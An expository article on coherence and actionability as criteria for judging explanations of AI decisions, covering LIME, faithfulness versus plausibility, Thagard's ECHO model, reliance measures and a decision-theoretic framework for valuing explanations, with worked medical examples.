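# Coherence and actionability as criteria for explanations of AI decisions: whether they fit what people know and help them decide

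## What the two criteria mean

An explanation of an AI decision is information given to a person about why an AI system produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI judge explanations by many criteria, including coherence and actionability. Coherence is how well an explanation agrees with what the person, or the person's field, already knows. Actionability is how far it helps the person decide or act better than they would without it. An explanation that looks sensible to a doctor could help the doctor make better decisions, but it could also make those decisions worse, or make the doctor agree with the AI more often without deciding any better.

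### Forms of explanation

Suppose a doctor is reading a chest X-ray. Software estimates an 80% risk of pneumonia and overlays a heatmap that shows part of the left lung in red. The heatmap is a saliency map, which colours each part of an image by its influence on the model's output. Saliency maps are one kind of feature attribution, a method that scores every input (a pixel, a word, a lab value) by its influence. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The display lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

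Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model *g* to the results by minimising *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where *L* is the error *g* makes in approximating the real model *f*, *π* is the weighting by closeness, and *Ω* is the complexity of *g*. When *g* is linear, its coefficients are the scores. So the doctor sees a description of *g*, which is a good guide to *f* only for similar cases, and only if a model that simple can approximate *f* there.

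A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. For example, the risk would have been below 50% if the white cell count had been normal. Explanations can also be free text, with no restriction on their content. A sentence such as "the risk is high because the model found signs of high risk" has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information. Researchers call this a placebic explanation.

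*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Lists of feature scores appeared in 27% of them, heatmaps in 21% and text in 12%. These papers predate the wide use of chatbots. Counterfactuals answer a different question but are presented in one of the same formats, so the review has no separate category for them.

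### Coherence

Nauta and colleagues define coherence as consistency with "relevant background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus". This definition combines what a person believes with what a field agrees on, and the two can differ. A junior doctor who does not know that pneumonia can be hidden behind the heart will find an explanation that marks that area in red odd, while a radiologist will think it exactly right. An explanation can also agree with a common misconception and seem right to everyone except specialists.

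Measures of coherence also differ in whose knowledge they use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, define coherence from the user's side, as agreement with what "I already know about the domain", and would ideally measure it by asking people. Nauta and colleagues also list an automatic test, in which researchers compare the explanation with what domain knowledge would lead them to expect, such as a region that an expert has outlined. A high score on this test does little to predict how the junior doctor will respond to the heatmap. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, tie coherence most closely to the individual user. They hold that a system can be consistent with a user's knowledge only if it contains some model of that knowledge. At a minimum, they ask every explanation to respect universal laws, such as the ordering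 of numbers.

Internal coherence means that the parts of an explanation fit together. Nauta and colleagues exclude it from their definition of coherence. An explanation lacks internal coherence if it attributes a high risk to fever and then lists a normal temperature. An explanation can also be internally coherent but contradict established medical knowledge.

Many papers use "plausibility" where others use "coherence". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. The two concepts largely overlap, but an explanation may convince readers through fluent prose or a tidy chart rather than by fitting what they know. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that a plausible explanation in this sense convinces people of the model's prediction whether or not the prediction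 is correct.

### Actionability

*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) defines actionability as the ability to support pragmatic action. It also finds that earlier papers used the word for very different actions and did not agree on what information people need to take them. Three uses of the word recur.

An explanation can be actionable because it helps a professional decide, for example by improving a doctor's choice between treating, waiting and ordering another test. It can also be actionable because it tells a person affected by the decision what to change, and such a change is called recourse. Sokol and Flach give the example of a bank. An applicant who learns that they were refused because of their number of active loans can pay one back and reapply, whereas an applicant who was refused because of their age can do nothing about it. They warn against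 reading such advice causally. Paying back the loan will change the system's answer, but this does not mean that the number of loans causes default. The distinction may not matter to an applicant who only wants the credit, but it would matter to a doctor, because lowering a lab value that the model uses may not make the patient healthier.

The remaining use is teaching, where the person learns something they can apply later, perhaps without an AI. Liao and colleagues list "domain learning" and "decision support" as separate situations in which people seek explanations. An explanation can serve one use and fail another. For example, the advice about loans gives the applicant a plan but does little to help a loan officer judge whether the refusal was sound.

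Mansi and colleagues define actionability broadly. Their catalogue of actions, drawn from interviews with doctors and teachers, includes changes of belief, and one doctor's "action" was to trust the application more. If actionability means helping people decide or act *better*, extra trust counts only where it is warranted. Decision theory can measure the improvement as a gain in expected payoff.

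### Faithfulness, and why it is a different thing

Neither coherence nor actionability measures faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Other papers call faithfulness correctness, soundness or fidelity.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much faithfulness and coherence can differ. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" if there was not, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. After they saw the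 same images with explanations that marked the influential patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The sample is small, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look alone. The example is still a clear illustration. The researchers knew the explanation was faithful because they had built the fault into the classifier. The explanation was also incoherent, since nobody who knows animals identifies a wolf by the ground it stands on, and this clash with what the students knew exposed the fault. Prior knowledge can expose a fault in this way only if the explanation is faithful.

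All four combinations of coherence and faithfulness are possible with the X-ray. If the red patch covers a cloudy area of lung that the model relied on, the heatmap is coherent and faithful. If the patch covers a metal marker at the edge of the film, and the model relied on that marker because it had learned that the hospital with the sickest patients uses it, the heatmap is incoherent but faithful. If the model relied on the marker but the heatmap highlights the cloudy lung, the heatmap is coherent but unfaithful. If the model relied on the lung but a poor explanation method highlights the shoulder, the heatmap is neither coherent nor faithful, and the doctor may reject good advice.

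The doctor sees only the picture, so cannot tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one that looks the same. Nauta and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any image and contains no classifier. A map like this can still seem to give a good reason for a decision if it outlines the right object. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation beside it shows how the model reached that prediction.

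Yet they also construct a case in which an unfaithful explanation helps. A text classifier's explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the classifier works, but users will still do better with them, because they will tend to believe the answers with sensible-looking highlights, which are the correct ones. Any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will have some effect of this kind. So better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful, and coherence can improve decisions if it varies with the quality of the advice. If every explanation looks equally sensible, coherence can't help users tell good advice from bad.

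Calling coherence and faithfulness independent means that either can occur without the other, though they may still tend to occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two in explanations that language models wrote for two sets of reasoning tasks. Another language model graded the plausibility of the explanations. The sample was small, and the paper advises caution.

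### Where the criteria come from

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, made "be actionable" a design principle, in a different sense from those above. An explanation was actionable if users could correct the system through it. Their prototype sorted email into folders and showed users the words behind each prediction. Users could change a word's weight in the explanation itself, and the classifier adjusted accordingly. The principles also included "be sound", but not coherence. The researchers wanted users' understanding of the system to become more accurate, which is nearly the opposite of fitting the explanation to what users already believe.

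The coherence criterion comes from psychology. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things to one another, lists probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs as the main criteria people use to evaluate explanations. It also reports evidence that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how probable it is.

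Sokol and Flach include both criteria in their eleven "usability requirements" for explanations. Nauta and colleagues later identified twelve properties. The table lists all of them, and the pairing is approximate.

| Concern | Sokol and Flach | Nauta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Truth to the model | soundness | correctness |
| Coverage | completeness | completeness |
| Stated limits and certainty | contextfullness | confidence |
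| Steadiness across cases and models | (under safety, not usability) | consistency, continuity |
| Contrast with other outcomes | | contrastivity |
| Length and difficulty | parsimony, complexity | compactness, covariate complexity |
| Order and format | chronology | composition |
| Control by the user | interactiveness | controllability |
| Fit with the user's needs | actionability, personalisation | context |
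| Fit with existing knowledge | coherence | coherence |
| New information | novelty | |

Actionability is not one of the twelve. The closest is context, which concerns how much the explanation matters to the user in practice. One test of context is how hard it would be for someone to follow a counterfactual's advice. None of the twelve corresponds to novelty either, although Sokol and Flach see a trade-off between novelty and coherence. A heatmap that highlights a spot the doctor had already noticed is coherent but adds no information about the patient. Any help it gives comes from what it shows about the model.

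### How researchers test explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no users. A program computes a score, such as the overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's outline. Human-grounded evaluation has people, usually lay people, do simplified tasks, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input. Application-grounded evaluation has experts do the real task, or part of it, as when doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanation.

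Evaluations at these levels become more expensive in that order, and also more relevant to actual decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. Researchers can estimate coherence at any level, and papers often measure only that. Testing whether an explanation helps doctors decide requires studies of doctors making decisions, and these are scarce. In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 22% of the papers included a user study and 23% of those used domain experts, so about one in twenty of all the papers did both.

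When people make decisions with AI advice, the main thing to watch is when they follow it. Overreliance means following wrong advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it.

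Experimenters often ask people for a decision before and after they see the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the results when the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. If a doctor was right and the software wrong, keeping the original diagnosis is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance. If the software was right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the diagnosis is incorrect self-reliance. If the doctor and the software agreed from the start, the result can't be used to measure reliance, even when both were wrong. A looser definition counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, including when both were wrong from the start, so rates from different experiments may not be comparable. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments and found that researchers had not settled on common measures.

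High accuracy can also hide the problem. A doctor who accepts every score from software that is right nine times in ten will be right just as often. Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate reliance, because the doctor is merely complying and would accept a wrong score as readily as a right one.

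## The case for and against judging explanations by what people already believe

Philosophers and psychologists were studying how people judge explanations long before AI systems needed explaining. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) proposed a theory of how people accept and reject hypotheses, and applied it to Lavoisier's argument for oxygen, Darwin's argument for evolution and some legal cases. The theory is precise enough to run as a computer program.

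### Thagard's theory and the ECHO program

In this theory, coherence is a relation between two propositions, which either hold together or resist holding together. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, states seven principles. They differ slightly from the 1989 set, mainly because Thagard added a principle on competition.

1. Symmetry: if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P, and the same goes for incoherence.
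2. Explanation: a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that jointly explain something cohere with each other. These ties weaken as the number of hypotheses needed goes up.
3. Analogy: if similar hypotheses explain similar facts, the hypotheses cohere with each other and so do the facts.
4. Data priority: reports of observations have some acceptability of their own.
5. Contradiction: propositions that contradict each other incohere.
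6. Competition: two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless some explanation connects them. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped kill the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as rivals.
7. Acceptability: how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. A hypothesis that explains only a few of the relevant observations loses acceptability if many of the rest remain unexplained.

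Thagard's program, ECHO, turns each proposition into a unit with an activation between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). It puts a positive link between units that cohere and a negative link between units that incohere. A special evidence unit stays at 1 and has a positive link to every observation. All other units start at 0, and in each cycle ECHO updates them together:

*a*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*)(1 − *θ*) + *net* × (1 − *a*(*t*)) if *net* is positive

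*a*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*)(1 − *θ*) + *net* × (*a*(*t*) + 1) otherwise

Here *net* is the sum of the linked units' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for the decay *θ*.

Suppose a patient has a fever and a cloudy patch on the X-ray. Pneumonia would explain both. Heart failure, which can fill the lungs with fluid, would explain only the patch. The evidence unit and pneumonia are each linked to both the patch and the fever, while heart failure is linked only to the patch. Each of these links has a weight of 0.04. The two diagnoses compete to explain the patch, so the link between them has a weight of −0.06.

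In the first cycle, the patch and the fever each rise to 0.04, and the diagnoses stay at 0 because every unit they link to was still at 0. In the second cycle, each observation rises to 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0764. Pneumonia receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each observation and rises to 0.0032, while heart failure receives it only from the patch and rises to 0.0016. After the third cycle, pneumonia is at 0.0090 and heart failure is at 0.0044. Heart failure keeps rising for a while, but as pneumonia gains activation, the negative link between them lowers heart failure by more than the patch raises it. The network settles with pneumonia at 0.51 and heart failure at −0.17, so it accepts pneumonia and rejects heart failure.

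If the reader of the film doesn't know that pneumonia causes fever, their network lacks one link, and both diagnoses settle at 0.17. The observations are the same, but the reader can't choose between the diagnoses.

Thagard's theory is less conservative than the coherence criterion for AI explanations. It gives observations some weight of their own, so a new hypothesis can replace an established one by explaining more of them, as the oxygen theory replaced the phlogiston theory. A researcher who scores a heatmap by its overlap with an expert's outline checks its fit with existing beliefs but leaves out the observations. ECHO, the program that implements Thagard's theory, also relies on a person to enter which propositions explain which. If a heatmap wrongly credits a prediction to the cloudy lung, ECHO will reach the same result as if the heatmap were right.

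### Why fitting explanations satisfy

People generally take a plausible explanation, one that fits what they already believe, as a sign that the conclusion is true. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023; XAI is short for explainable AI) calls this the validity assumption. It works tolerably well in conversation, where people regard a convincing story for a false conclusion as dishonest.

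But people also find explanations satisfying for other reasons. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* collects several examples. Lombrozo and Carey found that people tend to prefer explanations in terms of purpose, even for natural phenomena that have none. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. Other researchers found that people prefer explanations that are longer and mention more causes.

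The best-known experiments are by Weisberg and colleagues, who in 2008 asked 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts to rate explanations of 18 findings in psychology. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a reason, which was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Half of the explanations of each kind also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the reasoning. All three groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Novices and students rated bad explanations higher when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

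In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the design online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. The neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Unlike the original study, they did not find that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. They also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among lay people.

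The ratings of the bad explanations matter more for AI than the neuroscience, which gets most of the attention. The bad explanations were placebic, meaning they explained nothing, yet they averaged 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.89 for the good ones. Even some experts gave them two or three points. So people's sense that an explanation is satisfying carries only a little information about its quality.

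### The argument for the criterion

The case for coherence has two premises and a conclusion:

- People understand new information through what they already know.
- When an explanation clashes with sound domain knowledge, the model is probably faulty.
- So coherent explanations serve users better.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for intelligibility, on the premise that people need it to make sense of an explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a criterion partly because it makes explanations easier to interpret and people more willing to accept them, though that willingness is a doubtful benefit when the AI's output may be wrong.

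The premise about understanding is true, but it shows only that readers must know the concepts an explanation uses. They don't have to agree with the model's reasoning. Jin and colleagues describe a model that tells bees from flies and recognises a bee by the flowers around it. A heatmap over the flowers may puzzle people, but with a caption naming the flowers, they understand at once what the model is doing, even though nobody would identify a bee that way. The students who saw the husky and wolf explanations could likewise understand the model's reasoning without agreeing with it.

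The premise about clashes is weaker. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), citing Gilpin and colleagues, notes that an explanation that looks unreasonable may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation method. The model may also be accurate for reasons that look strange. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* stresses that an explanation describes the model, not the world, and that a very accurate model may have learned little that matches our understanding. The user may also be mistaken. A clash is therefore evidence of a fault, but its strength depends on how often each of these causes occurs.

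### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Thagard defends coherence partly by arguing that people rarely have the probabilities they would need to do better. A simulation of Copernicus's case against Ptolemy had 143 propositions, and Thagard estimated that a probabilistic version would need 45,348 conditional probabilities. A case with a single output and a single explanation needs only three numbers.

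Suppose, purely for illustration, that faulty outputs get odd-looking explanations 60% of the time and sound outputs get them 10% of the time. If one output in ten is faulty, Bayes' rule gives

P(faulty | odd) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

An odd explanation should cut the doctor's trust in the output from 90% to 60%. That is a good reason to check the patient again, but the output is still more likely to be sound than faulty. A sensible explanation should raise trust to about 95%. The answer depends heavily on how often the software fails:

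| Faulty outputs overall | Chance of a fault after an odd explanation | After a sensible explanation | After any explanation, if all look sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 72% | 16% | 30% |

The last column shows what happens if a developer makes every explanation look sensible. Faulty and sound outputs then get sensible explanations equally often, so a sensible explanation no longer indicates a lower risk of a fault. Doctors lose a warning that used to catch 60 of every 100 faults, and those who don't know about the change will still read a sensible explanation as meaning a 4.7% risk when the real risk is 10%.

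The argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. If clashes between explanations and users' beliefs reveal faults, users benefit from seeing those clashes, and a developer who selects explanations for coherence removes the clashes.

### Objections to aiming for coherence

Rewarding coherence also penalises accurate explanations of models that work in unexpected ways. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that the prior knowledge used in such scores is independent of the model. If the pneumonia software relies on the metal marker at the edge of the film, a heatmap that highlights the marker gets a low score, while one that highlights the lung gets a high score. Nauta and colleagues report the related complaint that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness.

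Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object on ethical grounds to pursuing plausibility in explanations. Someone explaining a decision may want to justify it and persuade others of it, but the person receiving an AI explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review whose writer found a history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. A model classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Its developers have also trained it to highlight the words a human would highlight, so it marks "disappointed". Readers therefore mistake the model's prejudice for an innocent error, a difference they compare to that between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie. Jacovi and Goldberg do want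 users to compare a model's steps with their own knowledge, once the explanation has shown what those steps were.

Jin and colleagues go furthest, recommending against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods at all. They argue that training a model until its explanations look right may lead it to use better features, but choosing an explanation method for its plausibility leaves the model's errors unchanged and makes more of them look convincing. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong output "misleading".

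Jin and colleagues also prove that if plausibility is independent of whether the AI is right, a person and an AI together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%. If the doctor accepts 70% of the software's answers, regardless of whether they are right, and decides alone otherwise, the pair is right in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of cases. Any other acceptance rate also gives a weighted average of 80% and 90%, which never exceeds 90%. But if right answers come with plausible explanations often enough that the doctor accepts 95% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones, the pair is right in 94.7% of cases. The proof assumes that people either adopt the AI's answer or ignore it, which Jin and colleagues admit is a simplification.

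The evidence partly supports the case against judging explanations by plausibility. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans with AI advice and rated each heatmap from 0 to 10 for how closely it matched their own judgement. The ratings averaged 6.45 when the surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it didn't. This fits the idea that plausible explanations persuade, but surgeons who had already reached the same grade as the AI may also have liked its heatmaps better. In a separate comparison of 16 explanation methods, those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is partly to be expected, since a method whose explanations are more plausible for all predictions will also have more plausible explanations for the wrong ones. Earlier work by the same researchers on two medical imaging tasks gives stronger evidence, because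 plausibility did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions.

Judging explanations by what users believe is also a problem when the model is right and the user is wrong. If a junior doctor finds a good heatmap odd, asking a radiologist solves the problem. But if the model has found something that no radiologist knows, a radiologist can't tell the discovery from an error, because both look equally odd. Only observations can distinguish them, and even records of past patients can mislead, as they did with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk.

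### Replies

Some defenders would reform the criterion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should consider the judge's expertise and, where a task is ambiguous, accept several valid explanations instead of comparing every explanation with one reference. This would make scores fairer to unfamiliar but reasonable explanations, though a developer could still produce a reasonable explanation for a wrong output.

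*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) questions whether faithfulness should come first, and proposes plausibility in context as a better standard than strict correspondence to the model. The users it studied never asked how the algorithm worked. One expert interviewed for the paper noted that generative AI can add something correct that played no part in the original classification. Such an addition could be more useful than a heatmap to a patient who wants to understand a diagnosis, but it could be dangerous for a doctor deciding whether to believe the diagnosis, because correct background information will make a wrong output look well supported. Another expert warned that a false explanation may do more harm in critical medical uses.

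Jin and colleagues still see a role for plausibility as a means to an end. They suggest measuring how strongly an explanation's plausibility correlates with the correctness of the AI's output, and choosing methods for which the correlation is strong. In the illustration, a developer would try to widen the gap between the 60% and the 10%. When Jin and colleagues first measured this for 16 methods on brain tumour scans, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4.

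## How to calculate what an explanation is worth to a decision

How much explanations improve a doctor's decisions depends partly on what the doctor is deciding, how much harm a mistake would do and what the doctor could have worked out alone. A hospital therefore can't use a correlation of 0.3 between plausible explanations and correct outputs, by itself, to estimate how many decisions will improve, or by how much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, combine these factors in one calculation. They treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve a particular decision. The method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

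### A biopsy as a decision problem

To use the framework, a researcher has to specify the actions a person can choose from, the possible states of the world, and a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*) that scores how well action *a* turns out in state *s*. The signals are everything the person sees before choosing, such as an X-ray, a prediction and an explanation. The researcher also needs to know how often each combination of signals and states occurs.

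In the main example, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Ordering no biopsy scores *ε*, a fixed number between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease. The expected score of a biopsy is therefore the probability of disease, so the doctor should order one whenever that probability is above *ε*.

Suppose *ε* is 0.5 and 40 of 100 patients have the disease. The X-ray is cloudy for 32 of those 40 and for 8 of the 60 healthy patients, so 40 X-rays are cloudy and 60 are clear.

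Without the films, the doctor has to make the same decision for every patient. Ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.40 on average and ordering none scores 0.50, so the best possible score is 0.50. Guo and colleagues call this the baseline, *R*(∅).

With the films, the doctor can separate the patients. Of those with cloudy films, 80% have the disease, so a biopsy is worth 0.80 and beats 0.50. Of those with clear films, only 13% do, so it is better to leave them alone. The average score is

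*R*(*X*) = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62,

and the X-ray is worth 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 per patient. In general, *R* is the score of an ideal agent who knows all the probabilities, picks the best action for each possible signal and averages the results. Nobody who sees the same signals can do better on average. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) had already used this comparison to judge charts.

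The value of the same X-ray changes with *ε*:

| *ε* | Best score without the film | Best score with the film | Value of the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

At 0.1 the ideal agent always orders a biopsy, and at 0.9 it never does. The film can't change the decision in either case, even though it is as accurate as before.

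### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Now suppose software reads the film, predicts a risk and produces a heatmap. Proposition 1 in the paper states that the heatmap adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has the film and the prediction:

*R*(film, prediction, heatmap) = *R*(film, prediction).

The proof uses Blackwell's theorem, a 1950s result about comparing sources of information. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the state, then the best possible score with A is at least as high as with B in every decision problem. The software computes the heatmap from the film and the prediction, so anyone with those two can produce all three. Someone given all three can also ignore the heatmap. Each set is therefore at least as good as the other, so their best possible scores are equal.

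The film and the prediction already determine the heatmap, so seeing it can't change the probability of disease. This is also true of LIME, even though it draws random samples, because the random numbers have no connection to the patient. By the same reasoning, the prediction itself adds no information if the agent has all the model's inputs.

The proposition implies that explanations of this kind can help only people who don't extract everything from the data. For chest X-rays that is everybody, because the ideal agent knows exactly how often patients with each possible film have the disease, and no doctor does, however logical. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people such an explanation is assuming those people are irrational, which is a harsh word for lacking that knowledge.

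Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text to a reader with unlimited computing power, who could decrypt it. For everyone else, decryption creates usable information. They measure usable information as the drop in an observer's best achievable prediction error after seeing the message, when the observer can use only a limited set of prediction rules. Processing can greatly increase this information, but only if the rules are limited. A heatmap could likewise add usable information for a doctor who would otherwise have missed the cloudy patch.

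### What coherence is worth to a doctor

Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of imperfect agent. One gets a blurred version of the evidence, and an explanation may reveal what the blur hides. Another knows the probabilities but chooses unreliably. This agent can use the explanation to estimate whether the prediction is right, for example by checking its coherence, meaning how well the highlighted features match what the agent already knows.

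An agent who knows nothing about how the features relate to the disease has nothing to check the explanation against, and can gain only if the explanation directly gives information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer, whereas this framework also allows for indirect help.

The framework can be used to calculate how much the cue improves the doctor's accuracy. In the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, 90% of the software's outputs were sound, and odd-looking explanations came with 10% of the sound outputs and 60% of the faulty ones. Suppose the doctor alone is right 80% of the time, including when the explanation is odd. A doctor who accepts every output is right in 90% of cases. If the doctor instead accepts only outputs with sensible explanations, the sound outputs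 among them account for 81% of all cases. The doctor decides alone in the 15% of cases with odd explanations, so overall accuracy is 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 93%.

So coherence is worth three percentage points of accuracy to this doctor. It would be worth nothing to a doctor who is right only 55% of the time, because the software is right 60% of the time even after an odd explanation, so that doctor should accept its output either way.

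### Three values

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which need different data. *A* is the decisions people make without the explanation, and *B* is the average score people actually achieve.

| Value | Definition | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | Past cases with known true states, and a utility function |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*, *A*) − *R*(*A*) | The same, plus people's decisions on those cases without the explanation |
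| Behavioural | *B* with the explanation − *B* without it | An experiment that compares people who see the explanation with people who don't |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from using the information about individual cases. For the invented patients it is 0.12.

The human-complementary value is the part of this that people's decisions don't already capture. Suppose the doctor notices 30 of the 40 cloudy patches and orders biopsies for those 30 patients, 24 of whom have the disease. The doctor scores (24 + 70 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.59, and an ideal agent who saw only the doctor's decisions could do no better. An ideal agent who also saw the films would score 0.62, so an explanation could add at most 0.03.

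The two values can also differ greatly in real data. In a house price example from the 2025 version of the paper, knowing the year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal agent's error by 24.2 percentage points if the agent started with nothing, but by only 9 points if it already had people's estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI advice, which can be valuable to a novice and worth almost nothing to an expert who already has the same information.

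People can have a lot to gain even when the complementary value is small. Suppose a doctor reads every film correctly but orders biopsies for exactly the wrong patients. The doctor could improve a lot, but the complementary value is zero because an ideal agent could score 0.62 without seeing a film, by reversing the doctor's decisions.

The behavioural value is the change in the score when people get the explanation. If a heatmap leads the doctor to notice 35 cloudy patches instead of 30, the score rises from 0.59 to 0.605, half of the available gain. But if the heatmap also prompts biopsies for 15 patients with clear films, two of whom have the disease, the score falls to 0.55, so the behavioural value is −0.04. The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value if people do worse without the explanation than they would by treating every case alike.

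In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and complementary values first and running the experiment only if both are high. Otherwise, the experiment may find no benefit only because the task left no room for better decisions.

### The chest X-ray estimate and its limits

Guo and colleagues estimated the theoretic value for real patients from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records and chest X-rays. It was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, with *ε* set to 0.5 for demonstration. (The invented patients give the same figure by design.) The researchers take this as a sign that explanations could help with this task.

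The theoretic value is a property of the task, so it is useful for choosing tasks but not explanations. It is the same for a placebic explanation as for the best heatmap. This is because, as Hullman explains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, an explanation can only help people extract information that is already there.

Guo and colleagues also calculated what an ideal agent would gain from each explanation alone, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), which they call its independent value. They tested LIME and another feature attribution method, SHAP, which averages each input's contribution over different combinations of the other inputs. They also tested two explanations that each show a similar past case, one with the same prediction and one with a different one. The past cases had more independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all four values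 were far below 0.12.

This comparison also has a weakness, because a placebic explanation that repeats the prediction has all of the prediction's independent value. Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match how well the explanations work in practice.

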